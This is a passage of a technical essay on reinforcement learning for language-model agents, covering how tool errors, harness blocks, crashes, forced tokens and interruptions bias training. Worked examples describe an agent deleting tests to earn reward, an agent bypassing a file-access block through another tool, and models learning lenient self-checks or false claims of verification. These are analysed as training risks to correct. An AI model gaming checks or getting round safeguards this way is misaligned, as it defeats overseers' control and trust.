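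Masking may produce these gains partly by keeping long passages of factual text out of the update, as well as by giving the model credit for the right tokens. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes the "search results" from its own memory, and masking them still improved performance. The policy-gradient formula gives no reason for a mask there, since the model chose every token.

As with forced actions, the mask doesn't remove a bad reply's effect on the return of earlier turns.

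### The four questions applied to tool failures

| | Tool returns an error | Tool call times out | Harness blocks a call and substitutes nothing | Machine crashes and the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the action replaced? | No, only the reply changed | No, only the reply changed | Yes, if doing nothing counts as an action | No, unless the designer defines a replacement |
| Does the normal continuation still occur? | Yes, when the tool works | Yes, when the tool is fast enough | Only if the harness sometimes lets the call through | Yes, in runs without a crash |
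| What does the record show? | The call and the error message | The call and a timeout notice | The call the model issued, or no action | A run that breaks off, often without a cause |
| Should the model act as if the event will not recur? | No, if tools also fail in normal use | No, if the same time limit applies in use | It depends on the purpose of the block | Yes, if the server was at fault; no, if the model's call caused the crash |
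| Status | Part of the environment | Part of the environment | Depends on the record | Part of the environment, unless the designer defines a replacement |

### Errors and timeouts

Suppose a model can look up a fact through an online service or in a local archive. The archive leads to a correct answer 75% of the time. The service works on 70% of calls, and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time. After an error, the model can try something else and still succeeds half the time. The service is therefore worth

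0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Only the replies differ here, so every learning algorithm, even Q-learning, includes the errors in this value. If the model recovered from only 20% of the errors, the service would be worth 0.69, and training would favor the archive.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and other details. During training, they deliberately made some calls return a message that the tool was not available. The models tolerated low failure rates, but at 10% they learned more slowly and scored lower. A modest failure rate is more serious in long tasks because more calls can fail. The successful example runs used to prepare the models averaged about nine tool calls. If each of nine calls fails independently 10% of the time, 61% of runs contain at least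 one failure.

A timeout on a single call also changes only the reply, but its cause is harder to identify. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model, describes timeouts unrelated to what the model wrote. The disks that stored the sandboxes (isolated environments where the model's commands run) were about 95% full at peak times, so sandboxes started slowly and timeouts spoiled 6–7% of all runs.

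Other timeouts depend on the model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can train other agents. In one of its test suites, which has a 600-second limit, the untrained model never timed out, while most of the trained versions timed out between 4 and 22 times. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents inside existing harnesses, lists execution timeouts among the failures unrelated to the model. That is correct when an overloaded disk causes the timeout, but not when the model times out because it has learned to work more slowly.

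### Blocked calls

Suppose a coding agent can either try to repair a bug, which succeeds 60% of the time, or delete the tests that expose it, which would make the checker give a reward of 1 even though the bug remains. If the agent tries to delete the tests, the harness discards the command and leaves the files unchanged. The agent has then lost a turn, and its chance of repairing the bug falls to 30%.

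If the record shows the command that the model issued, deletion is an action that has no effect on the files and is worth 0.3, and Q-learning learns to repair the bug. If the record shows what the harness carried out, the 0.3 goes to "do nothing", and the entry for deletion gets no data as long as the block always works. But if the harness fails to block one delete command in 50, the entry for deletion receives a reward of 1 each time a deletion goes through. Q-learning then keeps issuing the command, although it almost never works.

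Langlois and Everitt call these two readings a state transition and an action modification. As with the whisky in the gridworld, the designer can choose either one as long as the block depends only on the state and on what the policy does there. A harness that checks each command against a fixed list meets this condition. One that blocks a command because the same model misbehaved in a separate simulation does not, since the block depends on more than the current state and command.

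Under either reading, a block on particular commands depends on the model's own choice, so it is not an interruption in the 2016 sense. A harness that refuses every command while a person inspects the machine can meet the definition, because the refusal depends only on the history and the interruption policy is to do nothing.

Language-model trainers normally credit the tool call the model wrote, which is the one in the transcript. GRPO therefore treats a block on that call as a state transition.

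A harness can also change a call by accident. *ClawGym II* warns that the software that reads tool calls may in rare cases cut off a correctly written call. If the trainer assigns the resulting reward to the call as written, the model may become less likely to write correct calls because of a fault in the harness. When a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, Search-R1 adds the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the transcript, so the model at least has evidence that something went wrong.

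### Crashes

A crash doesn't replace the model's action with another one. The designer could make it an interruption by adding an action called "end the run" and an interruption policy that always chooses it. This works only if the chance of a crash depends on the history and not on the call the model is about to make. A power failure meets this condition, but a crash doesn't if the model's call runs a program that uses up the machine's memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that agents' commands have damaged the systems they ran on, both through deliberate attempts to get around restrictions and through ordinary mistakes.

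Even where the definition fits, it doesn't change a GRPO update, because the return still includes the effect of the crash. The score the trainer gives the crashed run matters much more. Suppose a model always solves a task, but one of its eight runs crashes because of a server fault. If the trainer scores that run as 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38. Without the crashed run, all the advantages would be 0 and there would be no update. If crashes have nothing to do with what the model wrote, these errors average out over many groups, but they still add noise. They don't average out when longer runs are more likely to crash, because training then favors short ones.

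Leaving out every crashed run can create the same bias as joint filtering of truncated responses, because the trainer would then score a method that often runs out of memory only on the runs that don't crash.

Trainers therefore need to know whether the agent caused the failure. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Explore More, Drift Less*, where they train a model to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. They give a score of 0 to a timeout that the agent causes, but remove a run broken by a server fault before GRPO computes the group's average. rLLM, the software used to train the coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), applies the same rule to all timeouts, whatever their cause.

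| Source | Event | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Timeout caused by the agent | Scores 0 |
| Pu and colleagues | Crash caused by a server | Left out of the average and the loss |
| *ClawGym II* | Explicit sandbox failure, such as a failed start | Left out of the average and the loss |
| rLLM | Timeout or excessive length | Left out of the loss |
| Wu and colleagues | Excessive length | Left out of the loss but kept in the average |
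| Wu and colleagues | Format error by the model | Scores 0 |
| Xue and colleagues | Turn with neither complete code nor an answer | Whole run left out of the loss |

Many failures begin outside the tools. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, attributes 56% of the software failures in its reinforcement learning to the program that generates the model's text, including its timeouts. Sandboxes and tool calls account for 36%. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how many runs failed.

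*Belayer* (2026) proposes recovering a run instead of scoring it. After a crash, the system restores the files, running programs and matching text from just after the last completed action, and the model continues from there. If the recovery is complete, the learner has nothing to adapt to. But recovery can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has already sent.

A trainer can also give an unfinished run a score of its own. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately stop coding agents after a fixed number of turns, and a second model scores the work so far against a list of criteria for that task. An agent trained this way solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The same kind of score could stand in for the missing result of a crashed run. It would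 be a rough substitute, because the early scores agreed with the final results only about 60–65% of the time when Yao and colleagues compared pairs of runs.

### What the experiments show about broken runs

The largest reported gain from dropping runs involves a failure by the model, not a tool. Xue and colleagues found that Python's output often differs from the model's training text. After reading such output, the model tends to choose improbable tokens, which become part of the input for the next turn. Eventually the model may write what they call a void turn, which contains neither complete code nor an answer.

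Improbable tokens can destabilize training. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, its probability ratio is 10. In a run with a negative score, PPO's clipping doesn't limit this ratio, because the next update would lower the token's probability again. A few such tokens can produce a very large update.

| Training method | AIME24 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training over several turns | 20.8 | 73.1 |
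| Stop at a void turn but keep the run | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out every run with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Most of the gain comes from leaving the runs out, since stopping them early helped much less. Xue and colleagues say the filter helps because it blocks the very large updates and keeps training from penalizing good early turns for a later collapse. The scores for the first two methods are the best they reached within 1,000 training steps, because their training was unstable. As with overlong filtering, the model's own behavior determines which runs the trainer drops, so the result doesn't show that dropping runs after a server fault would bring a similar gain.

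The evidence on server faults is less controlled. The KAT-Coder team traced many training failures to the sandboxes and to bugs in its own software. After repairs, the share of runs with wrong sandbox feedback fell from about 16% to under 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. If the errors had flipped 16% of the rewards at random, the average reward difference between a good method and a bad one would have shrunk to 68% of its true size, without changing sign. Errors that affect one method more than another can make training favor the worse one. The report compares training before and after several repairs, so it can't show which repair mattered most.

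*Singularity-Bench* describes an extreme case, a run in which a mistake in the training setup caused health checks to cancel 224 of 455 trials. The agent then trained a model on 72 trials, including 26 canceled ones that it had labeled with a reward of 0. The trained model solved 9 of 100 programming tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The canceled trials can't fully explain the drop, because the training data also left out the tools' replies and almost all of the samples came from the untrained model.

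### When a workaround is the wanted skill

If tools will also fail in normal use, a model should learn to retry a call, correct its code or find another source. Rewarding the final answer encourages this, because a run that recovers from an error scores higher than one that gives up. Xue and colleagues used another language model to look for such corrections in runs that ended with the right answer. It found them in 38.0% of these runs by their 32-billion-parameter model and 25.8% of those by a model that had first learned from worked examples.

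Adapting to a fault is harmful when the fault occurs only in training. In the earlier example, the model preferred the local archive if it could recover from only 20% of the service's errors. If the service never fails in normal use, the service is worth 0.9 there and the archive 0.75. The model has then learned to avoid the better tool because the training servers were unreliable. The trainer should repair the servers or leave out the affected runs, provided the faults don't depend on what the model does.

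A deliberate block calls for the opposite behavior. Suppose the harness refuses access to a private file. In a group of four runs, three stop and report the refusal, and one reads the same contents through another tool and solves the task. GRPO gives the successful run +1.7 and the others −0.6, as it would if the obstacle had been a broken server. To teach the model to respect the block, the trainer has to change the reward, for example by giving 0 to the run that got around it and 1 to those that reported it. To do this, the trainer needs a record of which errors were refusals and which were faults. The harness also has to return different error messages for the two, because identical messages would give the model no basis for deciding whether to look for another route.

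## Edits, forced tokens and stops while a response is being written

A failed tool call changes what the model reads between its own messages. Software or people can also change a token, add text or stop the response while the model is still writing a message. These events come closest to the 2016 definition of interruption, in which an action from a fixed interruption policy replaces the agent's own, but not all of them meet it.

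### Replacing a token and adding text

Suppose the model has written "17 × 24 =" and chooses "408" as its next token, but a program discards that token and writes "398". The text is now "17 × 24 = 398", as it would be if the model had chosen "398" itself. The resulting text depends only on the earlier text and the token added, not on who wrote that token, so the program has replaced an action and changed nothing else.

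Now suppose "408" stays, and a user adds "Sorry, I meant 17 × 25." In plain text generation, writing "408" leads to the old text plus "408". Here the same token in the same state leads to a text that also includes the user's sentence. The user has changed the result of the action but not the action. The added sentence is an observation, like a tool's reply.

A trainer could also record the user's sentence as a series of forced tokens, each replacing the token the model would have written. Q-learning would learn different values from this record than from one that treats the same text as an observation. With forced tokens, the value of "408" depends on the best token the model could have written next, as if the user had stayed silent, whereas with an observation it includes the chance that the user changes the question. Which record is better depends on whether the model should plan for the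 event. Users do correct themselves, so a trainer should normally treat their corrections as observations. For policy gradient, the choice doesn't matter as long as the trainer masks the sentence.

Only the token-level description can express this difference, because the smallest action is a whole response in the contextual bandit and a whole message or tool call in the turn-level MDP.

The 2016 definition also requires that the decision to interrupt depend only on the text so far and not on the token the model is about to write.

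| Event | What happens to the model's token | What triggers the event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program overwrites a token at a preset or random point | Another token replaces it | The text so far, or chance | Interruption |
| A program overwrites a token because of what the token is | Another token replaces it | The model's own choice | Modified action, but not a 2016 interruption |
| Software ends the reasoning part at a token budget | An end-of-thinking marker replaces it | The length of the text | Interruption |
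| A user or supervisor inserts a message | It stays | The user or supervisor | Observation |
| A checker ends the response after an error | An end marker replaces the next token | The text so far | Interruption, if the same text gets the same score whoever ended it |

### Two openings

Suppose a model can begin its response with opening A or opening B and currently chooses each half the time. Left alone, A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and B 70% of the time. In a random half of the responses that begin with A, a program overwrites one digit in the middle, and only 30% of these responses end correctly. The average for A is then

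0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The trainer masks the overwritten digit, but the opening's tokens still get credit for how the response ended. With the overall average reward of 0.65 as the baseline, A's average advantage is −0.05 and B's is +0.05, so training moves toward B, although A is better without edits. This happens whenever the program edits more than a third of the A responses, because A's average reward is 0.9 − 0.6θ, where θ is the fraction edited, and B's is 0.7.

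If the trainer treats the program's wrong digit as the model's own, the openings get the same credit as before, and training still moves toward B. Only what the model learns to write at the edited position changes. Edited responses succeed 30% of the time, so with a baseline of 0.65 the wrong digit gets an average weight of 0.3 − 0.65 = −0.35, and the model becomes less likely to write it. Without a baseline, the average weight is +0.3, and the model learns to copy the program's mistake.

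To correct the preference between the openings, the trainer has to change how A's responses count. One way is to leave out the edited responses. Of every 100 responses, 75 remain, and on average 57.5 of these are correct, so the baseline rises to 57.5 / 75 = 0.767. An omitted response counts as if it had scored the baseline, as in overlong filtering, so A's effective average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.767 = 0.83.

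A more exact method is to leave out the edited responses and give the remaining A responses double weight, so that each also counts for one that the program edited. A is then worth 0.9 again. This works because the program edited only some of the A responses and chose them at random.

| Treatment | Worth of A to the learner | Worth of B | Training moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the edited token | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
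| Credit the edited token to the model | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Leave out edited responses | 0.83 | 0.70 | A |
| Leave out edited responses and double the weight of the other A responses | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |

Helpful edits cause the opposite bias. Suppose A succeeds only 50% of the time without help, but a supervisor corrects half of the A responses, and all of the corrected ones succeed. A's average reward is now 0.75, so training moves toward A even though B is better without help. Langlois and Everitt mention a similar risk with a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but not afterward. Training on the supervisor's tokens can reduce this problem. With a baseline of 0.725, these tokens get a weight of +0.275, so the model learns to write the corrections itself.

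### A checker that stops at the first error

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The model labels each step of its work as right or wrong. If it labels a step as wrong, the software discards that step and the model tries again from the state before it. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

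When Yu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a separate checker with access to the correct steps ended a response once the model had made a clear error, since a correct answer was no longer possible. They wanted to avoid penalizing later steps that were correct in their own context. Stopping early reduced the training needed to reach a given performance but made little difference to the final result.

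The policy-gradient formula predicts this. If every continuation after the error would score 0, the stop doesn't change the return, so the tokens before it get the same credit as they would without it. Without the stop, the tokens after the error would all get the same negative weight whatever the model wrote. Those terms average to zero, so removing them reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

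This argument leaves out the division by response length, which Yu and colleagues keep from the original GRPO. If the checker stops a wrong response after 40 tokens instead of letting it run to 100, each of those 40 tokens gets 2.5 times the penalty.

In ordinary reasoning, a language model can often notice and correct its errors. Suppose a method goes wrong early in 40% of responses, and the model later repairs half of these. The method succeeds 80% of the time if left alone but only 60% if a checker stops it at the first error. Training with the checker would then favor a second method that succeeds 70% of the time with or without it, because none of that method's errors can be repaired.

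Yu and colleagues also masked the steps that the model had rejected, while still giving credit for the labels. They wanted to keep training from reinforcing a wrong step just because the model later solved the problem. They report that without the mask, the model could come to rely too much on rejecting and retrying, which makes its responses unnecessarily long.

Unlike forced tokens, the rejected steps that this mask removes were the model's own choices, so the policy-gradient formula gives a reason to keep them. Suppose the model proposes the right step 80% of the time and then always succeeds. When it proposes a wrong step, it rejects that step and still succeeds half the time. Its average success rate is 0.9, so a right step gets an average credit of +0.1 and a wrong step gets −0.4. If the mask removes the −0.4, the model still learns to prefer the right step, but the average update is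 a fifth as large. The benefit that Yu and colleagues observed must outweigh this loss, perhaps because the mask reduces noise.

The labels also show that, after GRPO, models that controlled the checks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues explain that needless rejections use up a limited number of attempts, so training rewards a more lenient checker. The models could not similarly influence the separate checker that ended their responses.

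### Forced ends to the reasoning part

Reasoning models usually reason at length, then write a marker that ends the reasoning and begins the answer. In budget forcing, software inserts this marker when the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens. The software can also lengthen the reasoning by adding the word "Wait". *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes budget forcing as a method for use after training.

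The forced marker fits the 2016 definition in the same way as a length cutoff, but the response continues and the model can still answer. In the earlier example, the short method succeeds 60% of the time, and the long one succeeds only in the half of its responses that finish. If the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning and is right with probability g, the long method succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5g. Training therefore favors the long method when g exceeds 0.2. If training improves these early answers, g can start below 0.2 and rise above it, so the same budget could favor the short method at first and the long one later.

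*Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) uses such a forced marker during GRPO training. It sets separate token budgets for the reasoning and the solution, so that long reasoning can't use up the space for the solution. Cutting off the reasoning of a model without this training can greatly reduce its performance, especially in programming. The training is meant to prepare the model for the interruption, and according to the paper, it helps the model put useful reasoning earlier and adapt to different budgets.

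A trainer should mask the forced end-of-reasoning marker. Suppose the baseline is 0.6 and responses with a forced marker succeed 30% of the time. If the trainer treats the marker as the model's own choice, the marker gets a weight of −0.3 on average, and the model learns to reason for longer because it did badly when it had too little time. During training the software still ends the reasoning at the budget, so the effect may become visible only when someone uses the model without a budget.

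*BudgetThinker* (2025) puts control tokens in the reasoning as observations that keep the model informed of its token budget. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent needs this kind of information under a time limit. In GRPO training, the length reward falls to 0 when a response exceeds its budget by a quarter. In tests with budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens, software cuts off the reasoning at the limit, adds a heading for the final answer and allows 50 more tokens.

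As with a length cutoff, these methods produce no reasoning beyond the budget. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning and then testing what answer it would have given at several earlier points. The training data contain both the early answers and the complete reasoning.

The method also rewards progress from one point to the next. If the answers after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are wrong, right and wrong, the progress rewards are 0, +1 and −1. This is meant to encourage correct answers at small token budgets and discourage reasoning that makes them wrong. Equally weighted progress rewards always add up to the score at the last point, so they cannot create a preference for early answers on their own. That preference has to come from how the method weights or combines the scores.

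Software can also prevent a model from ending its reasoning. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses GRPO to learn a special "continue thinking" token. Whenever the model writes the end-of-thinking marker, the software replaces it with this token, up to a maximum number of times. The learned token improves performance more than inserting "Wait" does.

This replacement is a modified action rather than an interruption in the 2016 sense, because it happens only when the model tries to stop. A model that learns from the results could learn to write the marker later or sooner. But here the trainers use reinforcement learning to improve the replacement token, so the interruption policy learns rather than the model.

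### Interruptions after training

A model can also face interruptions for the first time when people use it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They first let each model finish its reasoning, then went back to points between 10% and 90% of the way through and continued from there with one of three changes:

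- a forced end to the reasoning, sometimes with the start of an answer already written
- a request to answer faster
- a correction to the problem

When a marker replaced one token to force the end of reasoning, models generally did better the more of their reasoning they had completed. But when the marker came early on hard problems, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they often did this in code comments.

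A request to hurry is an observation, because the model can read it and continue reasoning. These requests did little harm on easy problems, but on harder ones some models stopped almost immediately and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

To test corrections, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues changed a detail in a problem, then gave the model the original detail partway through its reasoning. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often doubted the correction and went back to the altered version, even though they had been instructed to expect updates.

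The most effective remedy was to add a statement in the model's own voice that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets but only partly solved it on competition mathematics and programming. With this text added, corrections inside the model's reasoning worked slightly better than corrections in a new user message.

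The remedy shows that the distinction between forced tokens and observations can matter in practice. The correction is information from the user, but the added text falsely claims that the model has checked the source. If a trainer credited that text to the model after correct answers, the model would learn to claim that it had verified any message that appeared, which would be dangerous if the message came from someone other than the user.

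These tests measure how well a model performs after an interruption, not whether it has learned to avoid one. The researchers didn't update the models after the tests, so the interruptions had no effect on later behavior. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues suggest next training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing the failures seen in the tests. If done with policy gradient, this training would also teach the model to prefer openings that still lead to good results after a forced end.

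The main test would also need a change before it could serve as a training procedure in the 2016 sense. A cut at 30% of the full reasoning depends on how long the reasoning would have been, which an initiation function can't take into account. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens avoids the problem, and the researchers found similar trends when they did this.

### Pausing a response to load new weights

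Some engineers use "interruption" for a routine part of training. When an update is ready before the longest responses are finished, many systems pause generation, load the model's updated weights and then continue each unfinished response from where it stopped.

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind with "interruptible" generation. A single response may contain 1,000 tokens from one version of the model and 500 from the next. Interrupting responses increased generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With the whole system, training the larger model took 25.4 hours instead of 57.7, with nearly the same score on AIME24 (63.1 versus 63.0).

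This process changes the policy itself, as any step of ordinary Q-learning can. It doesn't replace the model's choice with an action from a fixed interruption policy. In the two-opening example, pausing the response instead of editing it would leave A's success rate at about 90%, apart from any effect of the new weights.

Fu and colleagues prove that a response generated by several versions of a model in turn is equivalent to one generated by a single policy. The proof depends on the token-level description, in which texts of different lengths are always different states. If the version changes after 1,000 tokens, for example, one can define a policy that uses the old version for texts shorter than 1,000 tokens and the new version for the rest. This policy gives every response the same probability as the interrupted process does. The policy may differ between responses because the pause can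 come at a different point in each.

The trainer still needs probability ratios to correct for older versions of the model, so the record must contain the probability each token had when the model wrote it. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on models trained for long tasks with tools, notes that recomputing the probabilities with the new weights doesn't replace this record.

Fu and colleagues use a version of PPO that gives two older policies separate roles. The trainer uses the policy that wrote the tokens for the correction, and a more recent version of the model to set the range within which an update may move. When responses could be up to four training steps old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.2 on AIME24 with this method and 23.3 with ordinary PPO. Training without delay gave 42.0. With no limit on age, the new method scored 36.9. Each figure comes from a single training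 run, and ordinary PPO did better at a maximum age of eight steps (35.7) than at four, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A language model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Systems differ in what they do with this cache after a weight update. Fu and colleagues discard it and recompute it with the new weights, so every token comes from exactly one version of the model.

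In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) keep the old cache to save time. After an update, the model computes the next token using the new weights and intermediate results from the old ones, a mixture that doesn't match any saved version of the model. To measure the effect, they loaded new weights every 64 tokens and compared the model's token probabilities with those of the newest version. The responses stayed much closer to the newest version than responses written entirely by an old one, and keeping the old cache increased the difference only slightly. Their system reached the same reward about twice as fast as one that alternated between generation and training.

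Later systems have adopted similar methods:

| System | What happens to unfinished responses when new weights arrive |
|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-3* (2025) | Generation stops briefly, then continues with the new weights |
| *Motif 3* (2026) | Generation pauses and resumes with the old cache |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) | Generation can stop after any token and resumes with the old cache |
| *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Each generating program finishes its current small batch before it loads the new weights |

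A pause can still bias training if it affects which responses the trainer keeps. *Motif 3* discards responses that are more than one update old. If long responses are more likely to exceed this age, the trainer discards more of them, which is the same kind of selection that overlong filtering produces. Fu and colleagues instead limit age by delaying new prompts when too many responses are waiting, so a long writing time doesn't remove a response from training.
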